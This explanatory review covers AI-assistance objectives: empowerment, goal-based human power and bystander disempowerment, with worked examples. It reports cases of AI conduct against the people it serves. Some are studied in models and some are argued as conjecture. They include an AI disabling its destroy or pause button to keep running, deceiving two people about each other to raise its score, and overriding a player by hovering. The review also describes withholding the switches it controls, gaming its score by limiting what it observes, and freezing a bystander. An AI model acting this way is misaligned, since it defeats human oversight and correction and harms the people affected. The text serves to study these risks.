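ESR earned 21% to 40% more than the random assistant. The comparison methods were weak baselines, since neither clearly beat random movement in any kitchen, and AvE's low-compute measure was not designed for a game of this size.

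In one episode, the simulated person put an onion in an empty pot, and the assistant added an onion to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot first might have been faster, but the assistant had learned to build on what the person had just done, which made the person's action matter more.

The experiments involved no real people, so it is unclear how well the method would work with someone who changes tactics or gets annoyed. The assistant must also be able to see the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error during play, which could be unpleasant for the person it practises on. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict what it observes might raise its score by doing so rather than by helping.

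Later work has used the objective in other ways. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a 2025 paper, applies it to language models that help people write code. Yang and colleagues trained assistants directly on a user's effective empowerment in a new set of grid worlds, mainly to study how this affected other people nearby.

### From empowerment to reward

Influence is useful to a person only if they can turn it into something they want. Myers and colleagues prove a connection between the two, which they believe to be the first of its kind:

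√EE ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the reward the person can expect, averaged over the goals they might have and the situations in which they might start, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number e is about 2.718. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. The person is Boltzmann-rational. They choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the reward they can expect after that action, given how the assistant behaves. If β is 0 they act at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably they pick the best action.
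2. The person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution. Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the possible states of the world is equally likely.
3. Every state is reachable. For some pair of policies, each state has a probability above zero of coming about.
4. The discount γ is close enough to 1, so the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

The proof also measures the influence of each action given the full history of states and the person's earlier actions. In outline, a single action hardly affects the distant future directly, so over a very long horizon it carries information about that future only by revealing what the person wants. Effective empowerment is therefore at most the information between the person's actions and their reward function. That information is limited by how far their behaviour departs from random choice. A Boltzmann-rational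 person departs from random choice only to the extent that they value some actions more than others, and Myers and colleagues show that this limits the information to (β × J/e)². Taking square roots gives the result.

Rearranged, the inequality gives a floor under average reward:

J ≥ (e/β) × √EE

As a made-up example, suppose β is 2 and information is measured with natural logarithms. If an assistant raises a person's effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.09, the floor on their average reward rises from about 0.27 to 0.41. Their average reward could still fall, for instance from 0.6 to 0.5, because both values are above the floor. The floor also falls as β rises, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest for the people who are best at pursuing their goals.

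A more serious limit is that the theorem covers the average over all reward functions, and an assistant could raise that average while making things worse for the one person it serves. The second assumption also gives no special weight to states that people tend to care about. It treats a person as equally likely to want the furniture moved an inch to the left as to want to recover from an illness. Myers and colleagues note that the argument would work for other distributions with a correction term, but designers would have to specify which goals are more likely.

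### A panel of meaningless buttons

Suppose a patient could be given either a panel of 256 buttons or a choice between an effective treatment and no treatment. Each button sets a row of lamps to a different meaningless pattern. The patient can press one button or make one choice, and every outcome is certain. The panel provides log2 256 = 8 bits of empowerment, and the medical choice provides 1 bit.

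An assistant that maximised the patient's empowerment would install the panel. If the patient already had the panel, adding the medical choice would double the number of possible outcomes from 256 to 512 and raise the score to 9 bits. Adding another 256 buttons with new lamp patterns would raise the score by the same amount, so the measure gives the medical choice the same value as the extra patterns.

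Klyubin and colleagues described a similar case in 2005, in which a creature in total darkness can produce a flash and see it. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both its eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing was useful. This is tolerable in a theory of how animals develop abilities, since a useless ability may become useful later. It is much worse in an assistant that decides how to spend a patient's time and money.

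In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of the point. In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and three moves to reach it. A robot can either make all four goals reachable or block them all and give the person a board of seven switches.

With the switches, the person can flip one of seven or do nothing on each of three moves. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals unblocked, the person can reach any of four goals at any of three times, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is higher with the switches, even though the person then cannot reach any goal, while unblocking the goals would make success certain. With more switches and more moves, the difference in empowerment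 can grow without limit.

The same paper shows that anyone who can reliably reach each of N goals must have an empowerment of at least log2 N bits, provided no history of events can satisfy two of those goals at once. A very low score is therefore still a useful warning that someone cannot have many real options, but a high score doesn't show that they have any option they want.

The two may go together in practice more often than these constructed cases suggest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and compared empowerment with how much an outcome would reveal about the person's goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and information about the goal averaged 0.497 bits. Within groups of 50 situations, both measures were highest for the same situation 57.8% of the time. But every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal,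 so there were no meaningless outcomes, like the lamp, to distort empowerment.

Leaving the lamps out of the sensor would fix the buttons example, because the panel would then score zero and the medical choice would still score 1 bit. But this fix depends on somebody having decided that health matters and lamp patterns do not. Measures of power based on the goals a person can reach include that decision from the start.

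Effective empowerment is another possible answer, and Myers and colleagues present it as a way to help people reach the states they want instead of all states. A patient who ignores the panel gains no effective empowerment from it. But the treatment choice also scores lower when the patient's decision is predictable. If an observer thinks the patient is equally likely to accept or refuse, the choice carries 1 bit. If the patient is 99% likely to accept, it carries 0.08 bits, and if they are certain to accept, it carries none. A bored patient who presses the buttons at random would get the full 8 bits from the panel. The score depends on how varied the person's behaviour is, and people often behave most predictably when a choice matters most to them.

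Neither measure depends on whether people get what they are trying to get. Suppose the patient has one button for treatment and one for no treatment, and somebody secretly swaps the wires. The outcome still shows exactly which button the patient pressed, so the capacity is still 1 bit, but a patient who wants treatment never receives it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure that ignores the labels on goals can guarantee success in such a case. This is consistent with Myers and colleagues' theorem, because their Boltzmann-rational person knows how the assistant behaves and would learn to press the other button, but it means that the theorem relies on people understanding their assistants.

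### More options than anyone can use

People can consider only a limited number of options, even when all of them are worth having. A menu of 1,024 pension plans has an empowerment of 10 bits, and a menu of eight has 3. Someone with only an evening to decide may choose better from the eight, particularly if a good adviser picked them. An assistant trained on empowerment has no reason to narrow the menu in this way, because removing bad plans lowers the score as much as removing good ones.

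The problem arises because the definition maximises over every physically possible sequence of actions, including ones that nobody would think of. Turner's attainable utility avoids this because it uses the human policy function, which includes people's limits and mistakes. Effective empowerment partly avoids it, since options that a person never takes don't count, but it still doesn't measure the benefit of a shorter list of options that leads to a better choice.

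### Giving options up

People usually have to give up some options to get what they want. Salge and colleagues regarded this as a clear reason not to use empowerment for some tasks, since an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal state where it has little. They were writing about agents that maximise their own empowerment. The problem is more serious when an assistant maximises someone else's, because it may then work against a choice that person has made.

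Myers and colleagues name this as perhaps the main risk of their method. Their example is a couple who decide to have a child. Parents have far fewer places they can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop people having children. Marriage, a mortgage and a long training course also reduce people's options. Some commitments eventually bring enough new options to make up for those they remove, and an assistant that looks far enough ahead could allow for that. But people also make commitments that never do, because they would rather have what they chose than keep their options open.

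The assistant might also keep a decision open for too long. Before the patient chooses between treatment and no treatment, they have 1 bit of empowerment from that choice, and afterwards they have none. An assistant rewarded for this bit at every moment would get more reward by delaying the appointment, even if the patient had already made up their mind.

Something like this happened in Lunar Lander when Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight. The copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing. Hovering gives more empowerment than landing because a craft in the air can still go in many directions. The copilot helped people only when the bonus had a small weight (0.001 in the study) alongside the reward for landing. Du and colleagues could supply that reward because they already knew that every player wanted to land.

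## Human power as the range of goals a person can reach

Channel capacity counts distinct outcomes whether or not anybody could want them. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have proposed counting the goals a person can reach instead. Their paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) presented an early version of the measure with algorithms and a small simulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), also by Heitzig and Potham, derived much of the measure from axioms, explicit conditions that they think a measure of power should satisfy.

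Their working hypothesis is that an AI can be safe and useful without knowing or even guessing what anyone actually wants. It needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave for each goal they might have.

### The chance of reaching a goal

Turner's goals are payoff functions, which can assign any number to any outcome. Heitzig and Potham use a simpler kind of goal, a set of states of the world, which a person reaches when the world enters one of those states. The goal of having a blue room, for example, contains every state in which the room is blue. A state is either in the set or not, so designers who wanted to give partial credit for a half-blue room would have to add another goal, such as having at least half the room blue.

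A person's capability for a goal g is their chance of reaching it, with a discount for delay. In state s, it is

- C_g(s) = 1 if s already belongs to g,
- C_g(s) = 0 if everything has ended and s does not belong to g,
- C_g(s) = γ × (the expected value of C_g in the next state) otherwise.

If the discount γ is 0.99 and a person is certain to reach a goal in ten steps, C is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If they have a 70% chance of reaching it in ten steps and no chance after that, C is about 0.63.

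Like Turner's attainable utility, C depends on a human policy function. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling people's behaviour as a mixture of habit and Boltzmann-rational choice. Habits and expectations about other people can reflect social norms, such as driving on the right. Unlike payoffs, C always lies between 0 and 1, which avoids the scale problem that affected Collman's percentage margin.

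### Why the formula has a logarithm

A person's individual power combines their capabilities for all the goals they might have:

I(s) = log2 Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

If someone can choose any one of k goals and be sure of reaching it, every C is 1 and their power is log2 k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much the measure favours reliable goals over uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula in four steps:

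1. Suppose that it makes no difference which goal is which, that power rises smoothly with every capability, and that unreachable goals add nothing. Suppose also that a goal with the same capability in two situations never affects which situation gives more power. Power must then depend on a sum in which each goal contributes an amount based only on its own C.
2. Suppose that moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The contribution must then rise more and more steeply as C increases.
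3. Suppose that delaying everything equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. The contribution must then be proportional to C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.
4. Suppose that power over two unrelated parts of life adds up. Someone with four certain options at work and eight at home has 32 combinations, so 2 bits and 3 bits should make 5. This requires the logarithm.

Most of these conditions are fairly mild. The preference for reliability in the second step is a value judgement, because it rejects the view that a gain in one goal and an equal loss in another cancel out. Heitzig and Potham defend it by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If each toss could lead to two different results, the person would have some influence over four goals but only a 0.5 chance of reaching any particular one. Both situations give 1 bit when ζ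 is 1, but the coin tosses give 0 bits when ζ is 2.

The axioms for C allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest for practical reasons. The axioms also allow any ζ above 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical, though this symmetry has little to do with how people value reliability. Suppose k goals cover every possible outcome. Someone who can bring about any of them has log2 k bits of power. If the outcome is instead a lottery that the person cannot influence, their power is (1 − ζ) × log2 k, which equals −log2 k when ζ is 2.

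### Scoring the four assistants

Another axiom requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so a person has always reached some goal already and their power cannot fall below zero. In the running example, this means adding a fourth goal with a capability of 1. With ζ at 2 and no discount for delay, the scores are as follows.

| | Chances for A, B and C | 1 + sum of squared chances | Individual power | Average chance for A, B and C |
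|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle assistant | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.76 | 0.82 bits | 0.47 |
| General helper | 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 | 2.02 | 1.01 bits | 0.53 |
| Single-goal assistant | 0.1, 0.1, 0.95 | 1.92 | 0.94 bits | 0.38 |
| Trade-off assistant | 0.59, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.15 | 1.66 bits | 0.83 |

The single-goal assistant scores higher than the idle one, although it lowers the average chance of success. The measure squares each goal's chance of success before adding them up, so one nearly certain goal counts for more than two moderately likely ones. One goal with a chance of 0.95 contributes 0.90 to the sum, while two goals with chances of 0.6 contribute only 0.72 between them.

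If ζ were 1, the ranking would match that of Turner's average power with equally likely goals, and the single-goal assistant would come last. It rises above the idle assistant when ζ reaches about 1.57. So whether an assistant that nearly eliminates two of the person's three options ranks above an idle one depends on a parameter that Heitzig and Potham chose mainly for its symmetry.

Channel capacity ranks the four assistants in the same order as goal-based power, but the two measures differ in other cases. If someone secretly swaps the wires on the patient's treatment buttons, channel capacity stays the same, but goal-based power falls because C is 0 for a patient who wants treatment and presses the wrong button.

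The panel of 256 lamp patterns is harder to deal with, because its effect on the patient's power depends on how designers divide up the possible goals. The panel adds nothing if the list of goals does not distinguish between the patterns, but it again adds about 8 bits if each pattern is a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals might appear in many more variations than others. If the list contained three slightly different versions of C, each as attainable as the original, the single-goal assistant would score 1.90 bits and the general helper only 1.07.

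Heitzig and Potham suggest that every possible state could count as a goal, which would avoid having to choose a list of goals. But every lamp pattern is a different state, so this would bring back the problem that a goal-based measure was meant to solve. Someone still has to decide which differences between states matter. They also suggest a middle course between their approach and an assistance game, in which the AI would give more weight to goals that the person seems to have.

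### Power over time and a policy that holds back

An AI that looked only at the present moment might increase a person's power today and ruin it tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham therefore define long-term power, L. For one person, with the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, it is

L(s) = −log2 E[Σ_t γ_r^t × 2^(−I(s_t))]

Here E is the expected value over everything that might happen, s_t is the state t steps from now, and γ_r determines how much the future counts. The term 2^(−I) is large when the person can reach few goals, so periods of little power lower L more than periods of great power raise it. With two periods and no discount, 2 bits in each gives an L of 1, while 1 bit followed by 3 bits gives only 0.68, although the average is the same. If the first period has 1 bit, even unlimited power in the second would only raise L to 1.

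The axioms for combining power over time allow formulas in which swings in power lower the total, raise it or make no difference. The axioms for combining uncertain futures leave a similar choice. Heitzig and Potham chose formulas that encourage an AI to keep power steady and reduce uncertainty. The full formula also combines the power of everyone the AI affects, because helping one user can disempower a bystander, as Yang and colleagues found.

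The AI picks action a with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r × Q(a)), where Q(a) measures the long-term power that would follow from the action. A higher β_r makes the AI more likely to pick the action with the highest Q. When β_r is 5, an action whose Q is 1 bit higher than another's is 32 times as likely to be picked, while a difference of 0.1 bits makes it only about 1.4 times as likely.

If such an AI had to act as one of the four assistants and only present power counted, it would act as the trade-off assistant 80% of the time, the general helper 9%, the single-goal assistant 7% and the idle assistant 4%. Heitzig and Potham let the AI make some weaker choices because their measure almost certainly misses aspects of power that matter, and the AI's model of the world will contain errors. An AI that maximised L would favour actions whose scores those errors had inflated.

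However, this policy never reduces the probability of a terrible action to zero. The 2025 paper describes an AI that gains access to more and more switches, some of which would destroy the world. If it chooses softly, it might press one. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could plan as if it were going to make more mistakes than it really will, which would make it avoid such switches. It could then act more precisely than it had assumed when planning.

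### How many options to offer

Goal-based power includes a person's mistakes, so unlike channel capacity it can fall when a menu becomes too long. Suppose the AI offers k options, each leading to a different goal, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β. They pick the option they want with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Raising this to the power ζ, multiplying by k and taking the logarithm gives the person's power. This is highest when

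k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

When β is 3 and ζ is 2, the best menu has about 19 options. The table uses these values and leaves out delay and any goal already reached.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |
| 1,024 | 2% | −1.40 bits |

This is much more sensible than scoring a menu of 1,024 pension plans at 10 bits. But with the best menu, the person gets what they want only slightly more than half the time, and someone whose preferred plan was among the first eight would be better off with the shorter list. The measure favours 19 options because the person might want one of the other eleven plans, and it counts each of them equally. If nobody would ever want those plans, the AI has only made the choice harder by adding them.

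The size of the best menu also depends on the preference for reliability. With ζ at 1.1 instead of 2, the best menu would have about 191 options, and that number grows without limit as ζ approaches 1.

### Asking before acting

People sometimes give the wrong order by mistake. Heitzig and Potham model a person who wants an AI to do either A or B and makes a mistake with probability ε each time they speak. The AI commits in advance to acting once it has heard the order and a fixed number of confirmations. If the person fails to confirm at any point, the process starts again.

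Let k be the number of times the person must state their choice, including the original order. The right result follows from one round with probability (1 − ε)^k, and the wrong one with probability ε^k. Otherwise there is another round. Taking account of delay, the person's capability for the task they want is

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / [1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)]

With an error rate of 10% and γ at 0.99, C is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The best AI acts after two steps, an order and one confirmation. The 2025 model does not discount the first round, and with the same numbers the AI asks for two confirmations. The second confirmation makes little difference either way, so the exact number of confirmations is not very important here.

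By the same formula, the number of confirmations the AI asks for rises and then falls as the person makes more mistakes. It asks for none at an error rate of 1%, two at 30% and none at 49%, where the person's answers contain so little information that asking again mostly wastes time.

These calculations assume that the AI values only the person's present power. If it also values their later power, it has another reason to wait, because carrying out an irreversible order takes a choice away from the person. Heitzig and Potham argue that the AI will still obey eventually, since never obeying would leave the person unable to reach either goal. But in their model, the AI obeys because it has already committed to obeying. Without that commitment, it might have a reason to ask one more question each time, much as the empowerment copilot kept hovering instead of landing.

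### Labelled buttons

An AI's commitments can also help people plan. The 2025 paper gives an example in which a person wants task A or task B done, and the AI can either perform one immediately or respond to two buttons. Suppose the person never makes a mistake when they know what a button does, and ζ is 2.

| What the AI does | Chance for someone who wants A | Chance for someone who wants B | Individual power |
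|---|---|---|---|
| Performs A without waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Responds to unlabelled buttons | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Commits to labelled buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

The unlabelled buttons work perfectly, but the person has to guess what each one does. Labels don't change channel capacity, so an AI that maximised it would have no reason to add them. Under the goal-based measure, the AI has a reason to label the buttons and keep its promises.

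Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for one perfectly rational person and an AI that maximises L fully. If the AI can bind itself to a complete plan, and the person does not care about the commitment for its own sake, the AI does at least as well by committing to what it would have done anyway, and usually better, because the person can plan around the commitment. An AI could not explain every detail of a complicated plan, so they suggest grouping similar goals and giving each group its own button.

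Human error weakens this incentive. In the example with two buttons, labelled buttons score higher than performing A immediately only if the person presses the right one more than about 71% of the time. Below that, the AI scores higher by ignoring the person and doing A, even though someone who wanted B would get nothing. So a measure that allows for human error can encourage an AI to take decisions away from people it considers unreliable.

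### Pausing and destroying the AI

An AI that helps someone reach more goals has a reason to keep running. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. The person can reverse a pause but not destruction. Each working button gives the person another option, but using it takes away the AI's help.

In their analysis, the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working for most settings. Suppose the person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it, and γ_r is 0.99. The AI then disables the destroy button if there is a real chance that the person will use it. The AI leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to use that button in fewer than about one step in 11.

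The AI allows the person to destroy it only when they are very unlikely to do so or would lose very few reachable goals. In another example from Heitzig and Potham, the person can again reach 100 goals with the AI's help and pauses it in 1% of steps. If the AI estimates a 0.1% chance at each step that they will press the destroy button, it leaves the button working only if they could still reach at least about 92 goals without the AI. If the estimate is 1%, it always disables the button.

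The 2026 paper gives the 100 and 90 in bits, but its formulas use them as effective numbers of goals, as the 2025 paper does explicitly. If they were in bits, the loss of 10 bits would reduce the effective number of goals by a factor of about a thousand, and by the same reasoning the AI would keep the pause button working only if it expected a pause in fewer than about one step in a thousand.

Heitzig and Potham describe the resulting AI as corrigible, but it does not meet Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience, because people cannot always turn it off. The more they depend on it, the stronger its reason to disable even the pause button. The AI also relies on its own estimate of how much people would lose without it, so if it wrongly judged itself helpful, it might resist the people who had noticed the error.

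One proposed remedy is to make the AI assume that it might stop working at any step, which should discourage it from making people depend on it. Another is to make it assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and work to reduce people's power, which would give it a reason to protect them against its own failure. Neither paper tests these ideas.

### A locked door

The 2025 paper describes two ways to calculate the AI's policy. In a small world that never returns to an earlier state, a program can work backwards from the final states and calculate every quantity exactly. In larger worlds, the AI can learn in two phases:

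1. For each possible goal, learn how a person would pursue it. The model assumes that the person expects the AI to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage commitments, and do not claim that it is realistic.
2. Keep that model of the person fixed and learn the AI's policy by trial and error. At each step, the AI's reward depends on how many goals the person could reach from the new state, and how reliably.

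Heitzig and Potham tested the two-phase method in a grid world where a simulated person wanted to reach a green square but could not open the locked door in the way. The AI had no information about this goal and treated every open square as a possible one. They set ζ at 2, β_r at 5 and both discounts at 0.99, and trained the AI five times from different random starting points.

In all five runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way so the person could get through. Nobody rewarded these steps separately. Opening the door made many more squares reachable, and standing in the doorway would have blocked them again.

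The experiment shows that, in a very small world, the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without information about the person's goal. It provides little evidence that this measure is better than others, because opening the door should also increase channel capacity, and Heitzig and Potham did not compare the two measures. Every goal was a place to stand, so the experiment also did not test how to handle the difficult question of which goals to count.

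It is also unclear how well the method would work at a larger scale. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to settle on a stable answer but are less sure about the second, where the AI's behaviour affects the person's chances, which in turn affect the AI's reward. They describe a version with neural networks but report no results from it. The 2026 paper leaves scalable estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

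### Conjectures and risks

The results on menus, confirmation, commitments and off switches come from toy models with one person. Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to follow social norms, divide resources fairly and be careful with dangerous objects, but the 2026 paper presents these as hypotheses without formal analysis. For example, they expect an AI to drive on the right where people expect others to, because a collision would reduce everybody's power.

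The 2025 paper has small worked examples of some of these behaviours. In one, an AI can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals while awake, but only one in a coma. With γ_r at 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million at each step. This caution is reasonable for a coma pill, but the same calculation could lead an AI to withhold a motorcycle, or anything else that adds one option and carries a small risk of permanent loss.

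The AI might also gain power faster than the person does. In another example, it opens a series of boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the AI can read the rest. It hands over the switches the person can read and keeps the others, because passing those on would take time without helping the person. Heitzig and Potham show that if the AI had to use its own switches to open the next box, it would do so. They think it debatable whether this is a problem while people's power is growing too. It would certainly be a problem if the AI's model were wrong, because the AI would by then have the means to act on its mistake.

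A more direct danger is that the AI could gain by misleading people about one another. Suppose two people can each cooperate or compete. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one competes, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both compete, each has a 1/6 chance. Someone who expects the other to compete does better by cooperating, since 1/3 is more than 1/6. The AI could therefore get both to cooperate by convincing each that the other would compete. Its score would be higher than if they had correct beliefs and one competed while the other cooperated.

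Both people might be glad of the result, but the AI would have achieved it through deception, which the measure itself does not rule out. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for differences between what people believe about one another and what the AI predicts they will do. They also say it is unclear whether such manipulation is undesirable when it increases human power.

The approach also depends on the AI's model of the world and of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce "convenient" errors in these models or in the list of goals, leading to wishful thinking. For instance, if the AI overestimated how well people choose, it would count a bewildering menu of options as empowering them. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

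Even the point at which a model stops can create such an error, because L adds up a penalty of 2^(−I) for each period. Without discounting, ten periods with 1 bit of power add up to a penalty of 5, while a single period with 0 bits gives a penalty of 1. If the AI's model ended when the person died, an early death could therefore score better than a long life with few options. Heitzig and Potham's examples of a coma and a destroyed AI avoid this because those states continue indefinitely. A model for real use would have to treat a person's death the same way.

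## Helping one person at another's expense

Most of the targets so far describe an AI's effect on one person. Suppose the user of the trade-off assistant shares a workshop with a neighbour who might also want A, B or C, and who has the same chances as the user without any AI (0.6, 0.6 and 0.2). The assistant gets its good results by keeping the workshop busy, which cuts the neighbour's chance of reaching each goal to 0.1. The user's empowerment still rises, and the assistant still passes the 98% version of non-obstruction, because both calculations use only the user's prospects.

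One could require non-obstruction for every person as well as for every goal. That would exclude this assistant, but also a lot of ordinary help. An assistant that improves somebody's job application makes it harder for other applicants to get the job. Where people compete for something scarce, designers need a way to measure what others lose and weigh it against what the user gains.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

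Yang and colleagues study an assistant that serves one user in a space shared with a bystander. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, so the rest of the team struggles to meet. This can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend it or know what the others want.

They measure the harm as a fall in the bystander's effective empowerment, the information that the bystander's actions carry about later states. Let J_B(π) be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows policy π. The disempowerment that the assistant causes is

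D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)

where π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant in the same surroundings. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above zero.

This definition can detect losses that relative reachability misses, because a bystander may still be able to end up in all the same states after losing any influence over which one.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. They call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

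η × δ > ε

Here η is the number of extra trade-off actions the assistant takes compared with the reference, with later ones discounted. The bystander loses at least δ from each, and can gain at most ε from everything else the assistant does differently. If η is 10, δ is 0.2 bits and ε is 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off.

The proof is mostly routine, because ε already limits everything that could offset the losses. The theorem is still a useful reminder that harm depends on what the assistant does as well as on its surroundings. For example, an assistant that could block a corridor harms nobody unless it does so.

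### Boxes, goals and a freeze button

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn a point for reaching it and then get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes and walls can block their way.

The experiment used 5 × 5 grids and four levels of assistant ability, with 100 randomly generated layouts for each level. In every layout, Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither received any reward for helping the bystander. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

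| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box without being on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For the assistants that walk around, the differences between the two objectives are small enough to be due to chance. The choice of objective matters much more when the assistant can move any box, and most when it can freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

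Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's progress, and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistant has less reason to do this because its reward comes from simulated futures in which the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for interference. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the assistant's restraint comes from a detail of the simulation rather than from the idea of empowerment. An empowerment assistant with a more accurate model of the bystander might learn to use the freeze button too.

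A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. Among the empowerment assistants, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box without having to walk around. An assistant with a body takes up space, and in one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. An assistant without a body has more ways to help the user without causing this kind of obstruction.

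These percentages use an unusual baseline, an assistant that acts at random rather than one that is absent or switched off. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because doing so would not help the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission, but the bystander would be just as stuck without any assistant. The trained assistant does worse than the random one only because the random one sometimes moves the box by accident.

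Using a random assistant as the baseline can also hide harm. A random assistant with a freeze button will sometimes press it, so a trained assistant could occasionally freeze the bystander and still compare well. The table therefore does not show how often bystanders would be better off with no AI at all. A comparison with Turner's off state would measure that.

The estimate of empowerment also differs from the definition. The program tries each of a person's possible first moves, moves everybody at random until three steps have passed, and records how much the first move reveals about where the person ends up. Using random moves keeps predictable people from scoring close to zero, but the result measures how much the bystander could do from the positions the assistant creates, without allowing for how the assistant would respond. The layouts were designed to start the user where boxes can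 trap them, so the rates may not apply to shared spaces in general.

### Rewarding the assistant for helping both

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When it maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest.

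Across those layouts, the bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. People who buy an assistant may not accept this. The equal weights also had no particular justification. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what actions each of them could take.

Another problem with adding up bits is that a large gain for one person can outweigh the near-total loss of someone else's options. This happens with the two neighbours when we measure each person's individual power I, which depends on how many goals they can reach and how reliably. The idle assistant gives each neighbour 0.82 bits, or 1.63 in total. The trade-off assistant gives the user 1.66 bits and the neighbour 0.04, which raises the total to 1.70, so taking over the workshop counts as an improvement by this measure.

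### Combining everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to people with little power. In a given state s, the aggregate power of all the people h is

P(s) = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ × I_h(s))

The parameter ξ (xi) must be above zero, and a higher value protects the least powerful people more. A person with I bits can be thought of as having n = 2^I options. When ξ is 2, each person adds 1/n² to the sum, which the AI tries to make small. Someone with one option adds 1, someone with two adds 0.25 and someone with ten adds 0.01.

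The table applies this to the neighbours, assuming that the general helper leaves the neighbour's chances unchanged.

| | User's power | Neighbour's power | Total | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle assistant | 0.82 bits | 0.82 bits | 1.63 bits | 0.63 |
| General helper | 1.01 bits | 0.82 bits | 1.83 bits | 0.82 |
| Trade-off assistant | 1.66 bits | 0.04 bits | 1.70 bits | −0.06 |

Both measures put the general helper first, but P ranks the trade-off assistant below the idle one because the neighbour has lost almost everything.

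Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, as they did for individual power. One is anonymity, which means that P depends on how much power people have but not on who has it. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population would leave P unchanged, so that the measure focuses on people who lack power. They also assume that moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as it does not reverse their order. Instead of this last assumption, they could assume that some losses to one person are so great that no gain to an equally powerful person could make up for them. With the remaining axioms, either assumption leads to the same formula.

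A corollary shows how strong the protection is. Taking away a person's last bit of power, so that they go from two options to one, cannot be made up for by any gain to k other people who start with one bit each, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ at 2, k can be as high as 3. The proof for this case needs only a little arithmetic:

1. At first, all four people have one bit, so each adds 2^(−2) = 1/4. The sum is 1 and P is 0.
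2. The person who loses their last bit now adds 2⁰ = 1 on their own.
3. The other three still add something above zero, however powerful they become. The sum is therefore more than 1, and P is below 0.

### How much protection is reasonable?

Heitzig and Potham admit that this much aversion to inequality might seem extreme. They defend it with the idea that everybody has some minimal rights, which other people's gains should not override.

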